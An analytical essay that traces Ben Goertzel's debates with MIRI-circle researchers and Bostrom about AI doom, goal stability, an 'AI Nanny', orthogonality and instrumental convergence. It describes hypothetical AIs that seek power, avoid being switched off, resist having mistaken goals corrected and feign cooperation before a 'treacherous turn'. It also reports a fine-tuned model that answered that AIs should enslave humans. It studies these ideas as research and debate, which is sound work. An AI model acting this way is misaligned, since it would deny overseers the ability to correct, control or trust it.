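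On hard takeoff, Goertzel disagreed mainly about timing. He thought one was possible, though he did not know how to estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely before an AI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. A LessWrong reader replied that the path to nuclear fission was also gradual, but the reaction itself was very fast. Years of warning help only if people use them to learn how to control what follows.

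Goertzel had named Hanson as one of several respected futurists who did not accept the Scary Idea. In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, Hanson confirmed that he doubted a "very local" takeoff, in which one unnoticed machine in a basement takes over the world within a month. But he expected the world economy to speed up suddenly, machines to do most of the thinking, and competition to produce creatures whose values differ from ours, so in that sense he thought a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI was likely. He could accept this because people's values already differ from those of their ancestors, and because he thought a world government strong enough to prevent it would be more dangerous. Hanson therefore agreed with Goertzel about what to do, but he was more confident than Goertzel that AI would end up with different values.

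Yudkowsky and Hanson debated a related question in June 2011, at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street. They argued over whether the first to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming or industry had. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it. Hanson noted that contrarians usually win such debates.

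Goertzel said he had no strong sense of how a hard takeoff would go if it started from an AGI that seemed friendly but was not provably so. He thought the odds would depend on features of the AGI that researchers had yet to identify. In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008), he had also left open how serious a problem "goal drift" would be in practice.

He therefore called only the fragility of values doubtful in itself. He also disputed how early and how suddenly a takeoff could come, and regarded the rest as unproven. That is enough to reject "highly likely", because the argument needs several uncertain steps to hold at once. If a hard takeoff has a 50% chance of happening, and a 50% chance of causing disaster if it does, the chance of disaster from a hard takeoff is 25%. But a 25% chance of extinction would still be a very good reason not to go ahead.

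### Is it enough that the danger is possible?

Goertzel expected readers to ask what would happen if the Scary Idea were true. He answered that showing something scary to be possible is "a very different thing from having an argument that it's likely". His logic was right, but a decision also depends on how much is at stake.

One reader in radical_negative_one's thread worked through an example. Let continuing with AI be worth 1 unit if it goes well and −1,000,000 if it ends humanity, and let stopping be worth 0. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the Scary Idea is right and, if it is, a 1% chance of extinction. The overall chance of extinction is then one in 10,000, and the expected value of continuing is

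0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 1,000,000 ≈ −99.

One reader argued that stopping was better, even though disaster was very unlikely. Another compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. A third replied that 1% chances come true all the time, unlike the tiny probabilities that make such wagers absurd. A fourth thought the 1% figure was at least a hundred times too high. Dividing either of the two 1% figures by a hundred brings the result to about zero, so the answer depends on numbers nobody knew how to measure.

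Another reader warned against treating this ignorance as a reason for caution in itself. Writing about climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman had argued that when people are unsure even of their probability estimates, the expected loss from a catastrophe can grow without limit. His critic Jim Manzi replied that, by this reasoning, people who knew nothing at all should spend all their money on the most obscure danger they could imagine.

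Goertzel would also have disputed scoring a halt to AGI development at zero. People die every day of diseases that AGI might cure, and he thought unaided humans might be unable to cope with the other technologies they were developing. He joked that anyone who avoided building beneficial AGI was "killing my grandma". If stopping left even a one in 1,000 chance of an extinction that AGI would have prevented, it would score about −1,000, far worse than continuing. But the institute wanted to postpone AGI until it was safe, not abandon it forever. The fair comparison is therefore with the risk during the delay, which Goertzel did not estimate.

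Goertzel said he worried much more about "nasty humans" using early AGIs to cause massive destruction. One LessWrong reader asked whether this was a different fear. Another explained the difference by comparing the danger of someone starting a nuclear war with the danger of a single nuclear reaction igniting the atmosphere. Governments can try to control who has nuclear weapons, but nobody could safely start a reaction if any reaction would ignite the atmosphere.

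### Provable safety and GOLEM

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions, and some of them concern physics, which scientists sometimes revise. This objection is stronger for superhuman AI than for most engineering. Einstein's corrections to Newton did not make bridges unsafe, but a superhuman AI might discover and use effects its designers did not know about. Goertzel added that no proof could rule out aliens who are waiting to eat humanity once it reaches an IQ of 333, though the same is true of every plan, including his own.

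Goertzel's best argument was that nobody knows how to turn "safety" or "friendliness" into an exact goal. Someone might prove that a system will always pursue goal G and still have chosen the wrong G. He thought people grasp their values mostly through experience and empathy, so an AGI would best learn them by living among people, though this approach offers no guarantees.

He also suspected that any AGI practical to run would be partly unpredictable. But an observer can predict what a system will achieve without predicting how it will act. A chess player cannot predict a strong program's moves, for example, but can safely predict that it will win. A safety proof would need the same kind of confidence about an AI's goals. Goertzel gave no argument that such confidence was impossible, but nobody had shown how to get it.

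Some readers thought that if a proof was out of reach, work on AGI should stop. Others wanted something in between. One doubted that a complete proof was feasible and expected it to contain as many mistakes as the program, but still wanted researchers to get as close as they could. Another pointed out that too much rigour is also dangerous, because a less careful team would finish first.

Goertzel did have a candidate for a provably safe design, which he considered closer to the goal than anything the institute had made public. He called it GOLEM, short for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture, and it has the same main parts as the design in his *Chinese Parent Theorem*. A Memory Manager decides which records of the AI's past to keep in a database for the Tester. As in the earlier design, a Searcher looks for new programs to run the AI, and a fixed Metaprogram installs the one that scores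 best. The score of a candidate program P is

score(P) = Σ Pr(W | P) × U(W),

where the sum covers every possible future world W, Pr(W | P) is the Predictor's estimate of the chance that P leads to W, and U(W) is the Goal Evaluator's rating of W.

In the Scary Idea post, Goertzel said only that GOLEM would need far too much computing power, and the formula suggests why. There are about 10^30 possible programs just 100 bits long, and a computer that scored a billion billion of them per second would need about 40,000 years to score them all. Useful programs are much longer, and each score requires a sum over an enormous number of possible worlds. A cleverer Searcher could skip most of the candidates, but nothing ensures that it would find improvements at a useful rate. Another problem is that the Tester can check a Predictor only against the past, and a much more intelligent AI would create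 situations with no precedent in the records.

In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel distinguished a fixed GOLEM from an adaptive one. In the fixed version, the Metaprogram, Tester, Goal Evaluator and database structure never change, which makes safety easier to prove. In the adaptive version, everything can change with experience. Goertzel saw ethical advantages in the adaptive version because it seemed odd to him to bind an advanced mind permanently to rules written by a much simpler one. But letting the Goal Evaluator change gives up much of the protection GOLEM was supposed to provide.

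In 2023 Goertzel and colleagues still described GOLEM as a very simplified picture, and said that the way goals would change in such a system was "not at all well understood". In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he looked for a formally sound and practical way to keep an AGI's goals stable or let them change only moderately. Despite his doubts in 2010, he had evidently not given up on formal assurances.

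### Whose wishes should an AI follow?

GOLEM would preserve a goal, but someone still has to choose it. Yudkowsky proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), in which an AI pursues "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", to the extent that different people's wishes then agree. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (March 2010), Goertzel discussed an example of Yudkowsky's in which Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is to stop Steve from hurting people. An AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, that he thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky concluded that the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

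Goertzel replaced the murder in the example with a marriage. Fred says he wants to marry Susie because she is smart and sexy. The AI finds that she reminds him of his mother, and that a more mature Fred would be disgusted by the match. Goertzel did not want any AI to overrule Fred by appealing to what he "really" wanted. He argued that part of being Fred is working out for himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way. Yudkowsky's definition partly allows for this, because the AI should extrapolate people's wishes only as they would want it to, and many people would want to make their own mistakes.

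There was also a technical problem, because Fred could develop in many directions and the AI would have to choose among the possible future Freds or average them somehow. Goertzel had seen something similar in experiments with OpenCog's logic engine. When he started with contradictory beliefs and repaired them one at a time, he sometimes ended up with beliefs very far from the original ones, even though there was a consistent set close to them.

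Goertzel's alternative was Coherent Aggregated Volition (CAV), which starts from people's current goals and beliefs. He called one person's goals and beliefs a "gobs", for "goal and belief set". The AI looks for a single gobs that does well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to everyone's gobs, and evidence for its beliefs.

Suppose three people live by a river with a factory on it. Maria wants a clean river, believes the factory poisons it and wants the factory shut. Tom wants both a clean river and an open factory, and believes the factory is harmless. Wei also wants both but believes the factory poisons the river, so what he wants is inconsistent with what he believes. Based on water tests, there is a 60% chance that the factory poisons the river.

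For this example, a set scores 1 for consistency if it has no contradiction and 0 if it has one. It scores 1 for compactness if two statements are enough to express it and 0.5 if it takes three. Maria's set takes two, because her wish to shut the factory follows from the rest. Similarity is the share of the set's three answers that match a person's, averaged across the people.

| Candidate | Consistency | Compactness | Similarity | Evidence | Total |
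|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's set | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 3.27 |
| Tom's set | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 2.57 |
| Wei's set | 0 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.6 | 1.88 |

Wei's answers match the majority on every question, but his set ranks last because his answers contradict each other. Maria's set ranks first, so the AI would aim to shut the factory, even though two of the three people want it open.

The result reverses if similarity covers only goals and counts five times as much as each of the other criteria. Tom's set then wins by 6.07 to 5.93, and the AI would keep the factory open and believe it harmless, although the tests suggest it is not. Scoring goals and beliefs together can therefore favour a belief for making popular goals compatible, even when that belief is probably false.

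Goertzel acknowledged that CAV has many free parameters, including how to average people's sets, how to measure compactness and evidence, which logic to use and how to weigh the criteria. He called this "a feature not a bug" and expected CEV to have them too if anyone defined it as precisely. He accepted that different groups might argue for different settings. Much of the original political disagreement would therefore remain, as a dispute about weights.

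Ed Porter, a reader of the CAV post, asked how CAV would treat a minority that cares intensely about something the majority opposes only mildly. Another reader, Tim Tyler, asked what would happen if AGI arrived before the brain scanners that could read everyone's goals. Goertzel suggested that an AGI already inclined to please people could invent the scanners. Tyler replied that this assumed the problem was already solved. Goertzel never claimed that CAV was provably safe. Its main advantage over CEV was that researchers could try a simple version on software agents straight away.

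### Experiments first

Goertzel thought that AI ethics needed experiments more than further theory. He proposed building early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, laboratory assistants, game characters and robot butlers, and studying their ethics along with their thinking. Researchers would develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the human race.

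Goertzel saw that people who accepted the Scary Idea would object at once, because they believed even an early system might take off. The LessWrong readers argued about this. Some thought that developers could safely test an AI's parts one by one, and that the danger would appear only when they ran the whole system. Others replied that anyone able to build an intelligent machine should also be able to build a test environment that could contain it.

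One reader in radical_negative_one's thread suggested a compromise in which researchers would build AGIs somewhat more intelligent than people, but would not let them improve themselves or control factories. The AGIs would design an architecture and prove that it was safe, and people would check the proof before building anything stronger. He thought a team working this way could stay ahead of reckless rivals more easily than one that built nothing until it had a proof. Another reader asked how anyone would limit the AGIs' intelligence, which is the hard part of the scheme. Goertzel's plan has a related difficulty, because good behaviour in an artificial toddler may not carry over to a system that can outwit the people testing it.

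The plan also relies on people being able to stop if the experiments turn out badly. In the same post, Goertzel wrote that the human race "is not going to voluntarily halt technological progress". If he was right, a pause was never really an option. A LessWrong reader suggested that, instead of pausing, several groups could improve their own copies of an early AGI at once if its code leaked, and the group that spent the least time on checks would get ahead.

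## How did the dispute continue after 2010?

In the year after the Scary Idea post, Goertzel developed the "AGI Nanny" he had mentioned there into a full proposal. The machine would impose the pause he doubted people would ever choose. The Singularity Institute's objections led to a longer argument about what a very intelligent AI would want.

### The AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed an AI that would hold back the Singularity while people worked out how to make it go well. He called the Nanny "mildly superhuman", although he also put it as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would watch the world through global surveillance systems and control a huge number of robots, as well as robot factories and self-driving cars. Its programmers would give it seven goals:

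1. Avoid changing its own goals.
2. Avoid changing its own intelligence quickly.
3. Hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
4. Help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity.
5. Prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals.
6. Avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
7. Stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it is misreading its goals.

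Goertzel argued that technology lets people do more and more damage with less money and skill. He imagined a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining terrorists. He thought that governments were too slow to keep watch and that a reliably friendly superintelligence was well beyond foreseeable science, whereas a Nanny was "merely" a very hard engineering project that might take a couple of decades. He found the idea odious, but thought the same of government, and he wanted people to look for something better. In a journal version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) also considered a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

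The 2011 article answers many objections. One was that the developers might install a secret override. Goertzel replied that they would have a reason not to, because rivals who suspected an override would probably capture and torture them for the password. He added that an open, international project would reduce the risk. Another objection was that someone might discover how to build a friendly superintelligence after 20 years and then have to wait another 180. He recommended patience, though "within 200 years" seems to allow an earlier handover. He answered "Oops" to the worry that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after the Nanny took charge, when it was too late to fix it.

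That last problem comes from the list of goals itself. A Nanny with a mistaken goal would resist changing it, and might classify any tool for correcting it as a threatening technology. Only the seventh goal offers a remedy, and Goertzel admitted that the Nanny might misinterpret that goal too.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, and his colleague Anna Salamon objected more broadly that a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI, according to TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg's *Nanny AI*. They thought, in particular, that its goals would probably have to survive radical self-modification. Goertzel replied in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) that one could probably build an AI well above human level without designing it to rewrite itself radically, and that Muehlhauser and Salamon had not explained why this was wrong.

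Muehlhauser took his explanation from Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who had argued that advanced AIs of almost any kind will want to improve themselves, protect their goals and acquire resources. Goertzel thought that this applied only to AIs competing with one another, and that the Nanny would have no equals. But a commenter on the dialogue pointed out that an AI has a reason to improve itself even without competition, because a more intelligent version would be better at whatever the AI is trying to do.

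Goertzel's restriction would still make the problem easier, because an AI's goals have fewer chances to change for the worse if the AI changes slowly. But the Nanny would have to stay ahead of human inventors for up to two centuries without improving much itself. The restriction also does nothing to ensure that the Nanny's goals are right to begin with.

### A random mind or a raised one?

The debate with Muehlhauser ran from January to May 1, 2012. The two men agreed that AGI was likely that century, that it could destroy humanity, and that a good outcome would take careful effort. They disagreed about the institute's confidence that anything less than a worked-out theory of Friendliness would end in disaster.

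Goertzel described a 2010 class at Rutgers University where Salamon, a guest lecturer, told students that a superhuman AGI built without such a theory was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly. He objected that nobody was proposing to build a mind at random. He wanted to build one with a roughly human-like way of thinking and friendly-looking goals, then raise it carefully and bring it into society. By his account, she fell back on saying that the risk was not zero and it was better to be safe than sorry. He said he had had much the same argument with five other people from the institute's circle, including Yudkowsky.

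Goertzel asked the institute to withdraw the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit it was an intuition. Michael Anissimov had promised him a rigorous argument after the 2010 post but had not produced one. Muehlhauser conceded that although the idea was a common view at the institute, nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, "at least, not to my satisfaction". He planned to write up whatever he still believed after trying to formalise it.

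The institute's case didn't depend on randomness, though Goertzel's objection was fair. A commenter on the dialogue argued without it that a hard takeoff would make the AI enormously powerful, that its goals would then become fixed, and that the results would be horrible unless those goals included everything people value. Since an AI would not arrive at human values by itself, someone would have to program them in precisely. Another commenter called the arguments for fixed goals questionable and said he knew of no impressive technical arguments for the two steps after that.

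The remaining disagreement was about how well raising an AI would work. One commenter argued that an AI designed on human-like principles would probably turn out human-like "unless something goes wrong". The reply was that if something is likely to go wrong, the AI will probably not be human-like. In a 2026 debate with Shapira, Goertzel still compared raising an AI to raising children, noting that his three adult children had turned out to be pretty nice people. Shapira asked how much of their compassion was built in. Goertzel agreed that children are born with the capacity for it and that an AI would need a suitable design. Parents never have to supply that capacity, so their success is weak evidence that an AI's designers could supply it.

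### Can a superintelligence have a stupid goal?

By April 2012 the two men were arguing about two claims by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means, such as resources and self-preservation, are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Together they suggest that a superintelligence could have a goal that is worthless to people and still have good reason to take control of the world.

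In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel answered the first claim with an "Interdependency Thesis", according to which intelligence and final goals depend heavily on each other in practice. The two theses can both be true, because orthogonality is about which combinations of intelligence *I* and goal *G* are possible, while interdependency means that the probability P(*G* | *I*) changes a great deal as *I* changes. Neither gives the probability that matters for safety, which is that of a dangerous goal given both the AI's intelligence and how people built and trained it.

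Goertzel's standard example was an AI that wants to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He called this a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser said he didn't know what that meant, since the goal is stupid only by the standards of someone who wants something else. Goertzel then roughly defined a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system, free to revise its goals as it learned from the world, would be very unlikely to end up with. He also suggested how an AI might lose such a goal. Working everything out from explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real mind would do much of its thinking by less deliberate processes, which might pull it away from some goals and towards others. He said he had no rigorous argument for this.

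Muehlhauser replied that an AI would have a strong reason to prevent such drift, because an AI that wants Mickey Mouses can predict that a future self with other interests will make fewer of them. Goertzel had used similar reasoning in the Nanny article, which said that an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic tendency to change them. The Nanny was supposed to avoid rewriting itself, so his two positions are not strictly contradictory. But he needed good goals to last and stupid ones to disappear, and he never identified a process that would distinguish between them.

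Bostrom's own example was an AI that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi, which he thought would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. Goertzel answered that calculating pi doesn't need a superintelligence, so the goal would very likely give way to a less idiotic one. A commenter pointed out that people already devote their lives to pi, looking for patterns in its digits, proving theorems about it, inventing faster algorithms and building special supercomputers to run them. This shows that a simple goal can occupy a great deal of intelligence, but not that an AI would keep the goal forever, since people who love pi usually also love other things.

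Other commenters asked what would replace the silly goal. One suggested that the makers or the government would shut the project down and build something useful. Another replied by imagining a paperclip-making AI that gives its owner a cure for cancer, uses the proceeds to buy a nanotechnology company, and explains that it needs all this to make really good paperclips. If an AI is useful enough while pursuing its goal, its owners may not want to stop it.

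Goertzel's response to Bostrom's account of instrumental convergence focused on the phrase "wide range". He argued that a means can be useful for a wide range of goals without being useful for the goals of the AIs people build. Gaining power might help with 90% of all conceivable goals, but if engineers choose only from the other 10%, none of their AIs has a reason to seek it. All of their AIs would have a reason to seek power if it helped with only 30% of conceivable goals but those included every goal a company would pay for.

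The logic is sound, but the second case seems closer to the real world. Money, computing power and not being switched off help an AI cure diseases as well as make paperclips, so the beneficial AGI Goertzel wanted would have reasons to seek them too. Muehlhauser added that a rule against seeking them might fail, because an AI that plans would look for a way around anything that blocked its goals. When a commenter suggested making the rule part of the AI's goals, another replied that this amounted to solving the whole Friendly AI problem.

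Goertzel also doubted that "optimising" was a good description of what a superhuman mind would do. He compared it to a dog's view of a human as an "eating and mating power", which is accurate but leaves out most of human life. The comparison is a good reason to distrust detailed predictions, including optimistic ones. But a dog's prospects still depend on what its owner does, whether or not the dog understands it.

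One commenter thought the institute should stop citing the orthogonality thesis, because AI researchers could accept it in principle and then talk about what was likely in practice. Another added that defending the thesis gave the institute an unnecessary burden of proof. If nobody knows which goals go with very high intelligence, anyone who expects intelligence to favour good goals has to explain why. That demand is fair, but it applies equally to those who are nearly certain the goals will be bad.

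In his closing message, Goertzel accepted that he was in much the same position as his opponents. He felt strongly that OpenCog could become a human-level intelligence and would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could argue only that this was plausible. "In my case just like yours, reason is far weaker than intuition," he wrote. He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, whereas stopping someone else's takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This is a mostly accurate description of modern democracies, but a poor rule for projects that might kill people who never agreed to the risk.

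### Did Bostrom supply the missing argument?

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) was the careful, book-length treatment the institute had never written. In a long review article, Goertzel (2015) judged it more rigorous and sober than anything from the institute, but thought its arguments for the Scary Idea were no stronger. He reduced them to three steps: many possible minds are powerful and indifferent to humans, the AGIs people build will be like that, and such AGIs will probably do bad things to humans. He accepted the first and thought the third hard to judge, since a very advanced AGI might go elsewhere and leave people alone. In his view, Bostrom had shown that the second was possible and then written as though it were probable. He complained that a chapter asking whether doom is the default outcome argued only that nobody could rule it out.

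This is largely right about the logic. Bostrom stated the danger clearly, as Muehlhauser had wanted, but gave no way to get from "a wide range of goals" to a probability for real AI projects. Goertzel conceded more in this article than his tone suggests. He listed six core beliefs of Bostrom and Yudkowsky and said he tended to agree with the first four. The fourth is that a human-level AGI with human-friendly goals, left free to modify itself, will probably stop pursuing those goals eventually. If so, a good upbringing determines only how the AGI starts out. He partly agreed with the fifth, that the AGI's new goals will most likely have little to do with human values, and mainly rejected the sixth, that this would quite likely end the human race.

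Another of his arguments creates the same difficulty. He questioned the idea that AIs will protect their own goals, suggesting that the winners of a struggle among superintelligences might be those willing to create successors completely unlike themselves. That would weaken Bostrom's argument that AIs will try to preserve themselves. But it would also put an AI at a disadvantage if it insisted that its successors share its kindness toward humans.

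Bostrom had also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. Goertzel saw no reason to expect this and proposed studying it in AIs below human level. Such experiments could show which kinds of training produce deception, but good behaviour in them would offer little reassurance, because a treacherous AI would also behave well while it was weak.

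Goertzel had a better answer to Bostrom's examples of goals that go wrong, such as an AI that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins. He thought this was mostly a problem for AIs that maximise an explicit score. He thought an AI that absorbed human values by living among people might avoid it, though he admitted that it could still learn the wrong lessons.

### Proofs and parenting

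Researchers outside the institute later took up the idea of provable safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed checking an AI against a mathematical model of the world and a formal statement of what counts as safe. Omohundro co-wrote the paper, as did the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. On 21 May 2024 Goertzel responded with the essay *Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept*.

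By 2026 Goertzel had some mathematical results of his own. He told Shapira he had convinced himself that a compassionate superintelligence with the right design would probably stay compassionate as it modified itself, because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He could not prove the same for an AGI at roughly human level, which would be too limited to model itself and its surroundings well. He said the main obstacle was that nobody had a workable formal model of the human world. He therefore had no such assurance for the stage when people would first need it, and he considered the period between human-level AGI and superintelligence the most dangerous.

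Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the case for doom in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Goertzel replied on 1 October in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* that they had again jumped from uncertainty to near-certainty. He argued that AGIs will be humanity's "mind children" and will start with some version of human values. He thought AGI would be safer if thousands or millions of participants developed it than if one company or government did, and that fear would drive the work underground or give control to a small elite.

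His new evidence was that intelligence and values go together in nature and in language models. He wrote that mammals are more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that humans extend their compassion further than most mammals. A commenter on the 2012 dialogue had already answered a similar argument, noting that humans are friendlier than chimpanzees but less friendly than bonobos, and that niceness doesn't seem to increase with intelligence across the tree of life. Goertzel also pointed out that training can influence how language models behave. That is encouraging, but it suggests that their values come from their training and not from their intelligence, as one would expect if orthogonality holds.

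A reader of the essay objected that Goertzel had wrongly described the book as saying that beneficial AGI is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares actually say that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, because developers train neural networks without designing what goes on inside them. Goertzel half agrees with this argument. He told readers that he was building Hyperon differently from language models partly to make it more capable of deliberately doing good. Another reader, who supported him, compared AGIs to children and admitted that even a well-raised child might become a psychopath.

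In 2026 Shapira divided the question into three claims: that an extremely intelligent AI with terrible values is possible, that such AIs make up a large share of all possible ones, and that people will build one. Goertzel thought the first was probably true, was unsure of the second, and said only the third mattered. He still called the orthogonality thesis "very dishonest and misleading". But he had tried and failed to convince himself that an AGI with nasty values would probably become kind as it grew more intelligent. When asked for his probability of doom, he jokingly answered π percent, since he thought nobody could estimate it rationally.

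Shapira then asked Goertzel how he would feel about a company that pushed AI past human level with no particular values in mind. Goertzel said it would not make him very happy. He wanted developers to put compassion into an AGI's goals from the start, and said that the mainstream industry was not doing this. His optimism was therefore about AGI built his way, and it gives little comfort about the systems that the largest companies are building.

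### Evidence from a trained model

One experiment on a commercial language model bears on both sides' claims. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. When they then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

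This supports Goertzel's view that a mind's values are tied to whatever else it learns, and that the apparent purpose of a lesson matters as well as its content. It counts at least as much against his confidence in upbringing, because a small amount of bad teaching in one narrow skill made the model behave badly in other areas. The training also left a capable model with much worse values, which is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. The evidence is limited, since the researchers measured only the model's answers to questions, and most of those answers were still harmless.

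Betley and colleagues did not test an AI raised the way Goertzel recommends. Goertzel told Shapira that OmegaClaw already sometimes misread its users' wishes and did the wrong thing, and that it did not yet have a sophisticated goal system. His team planned to add one by the end of summer 2026, with compassion among its main goals, and to begin testing how well it worked that autumn.
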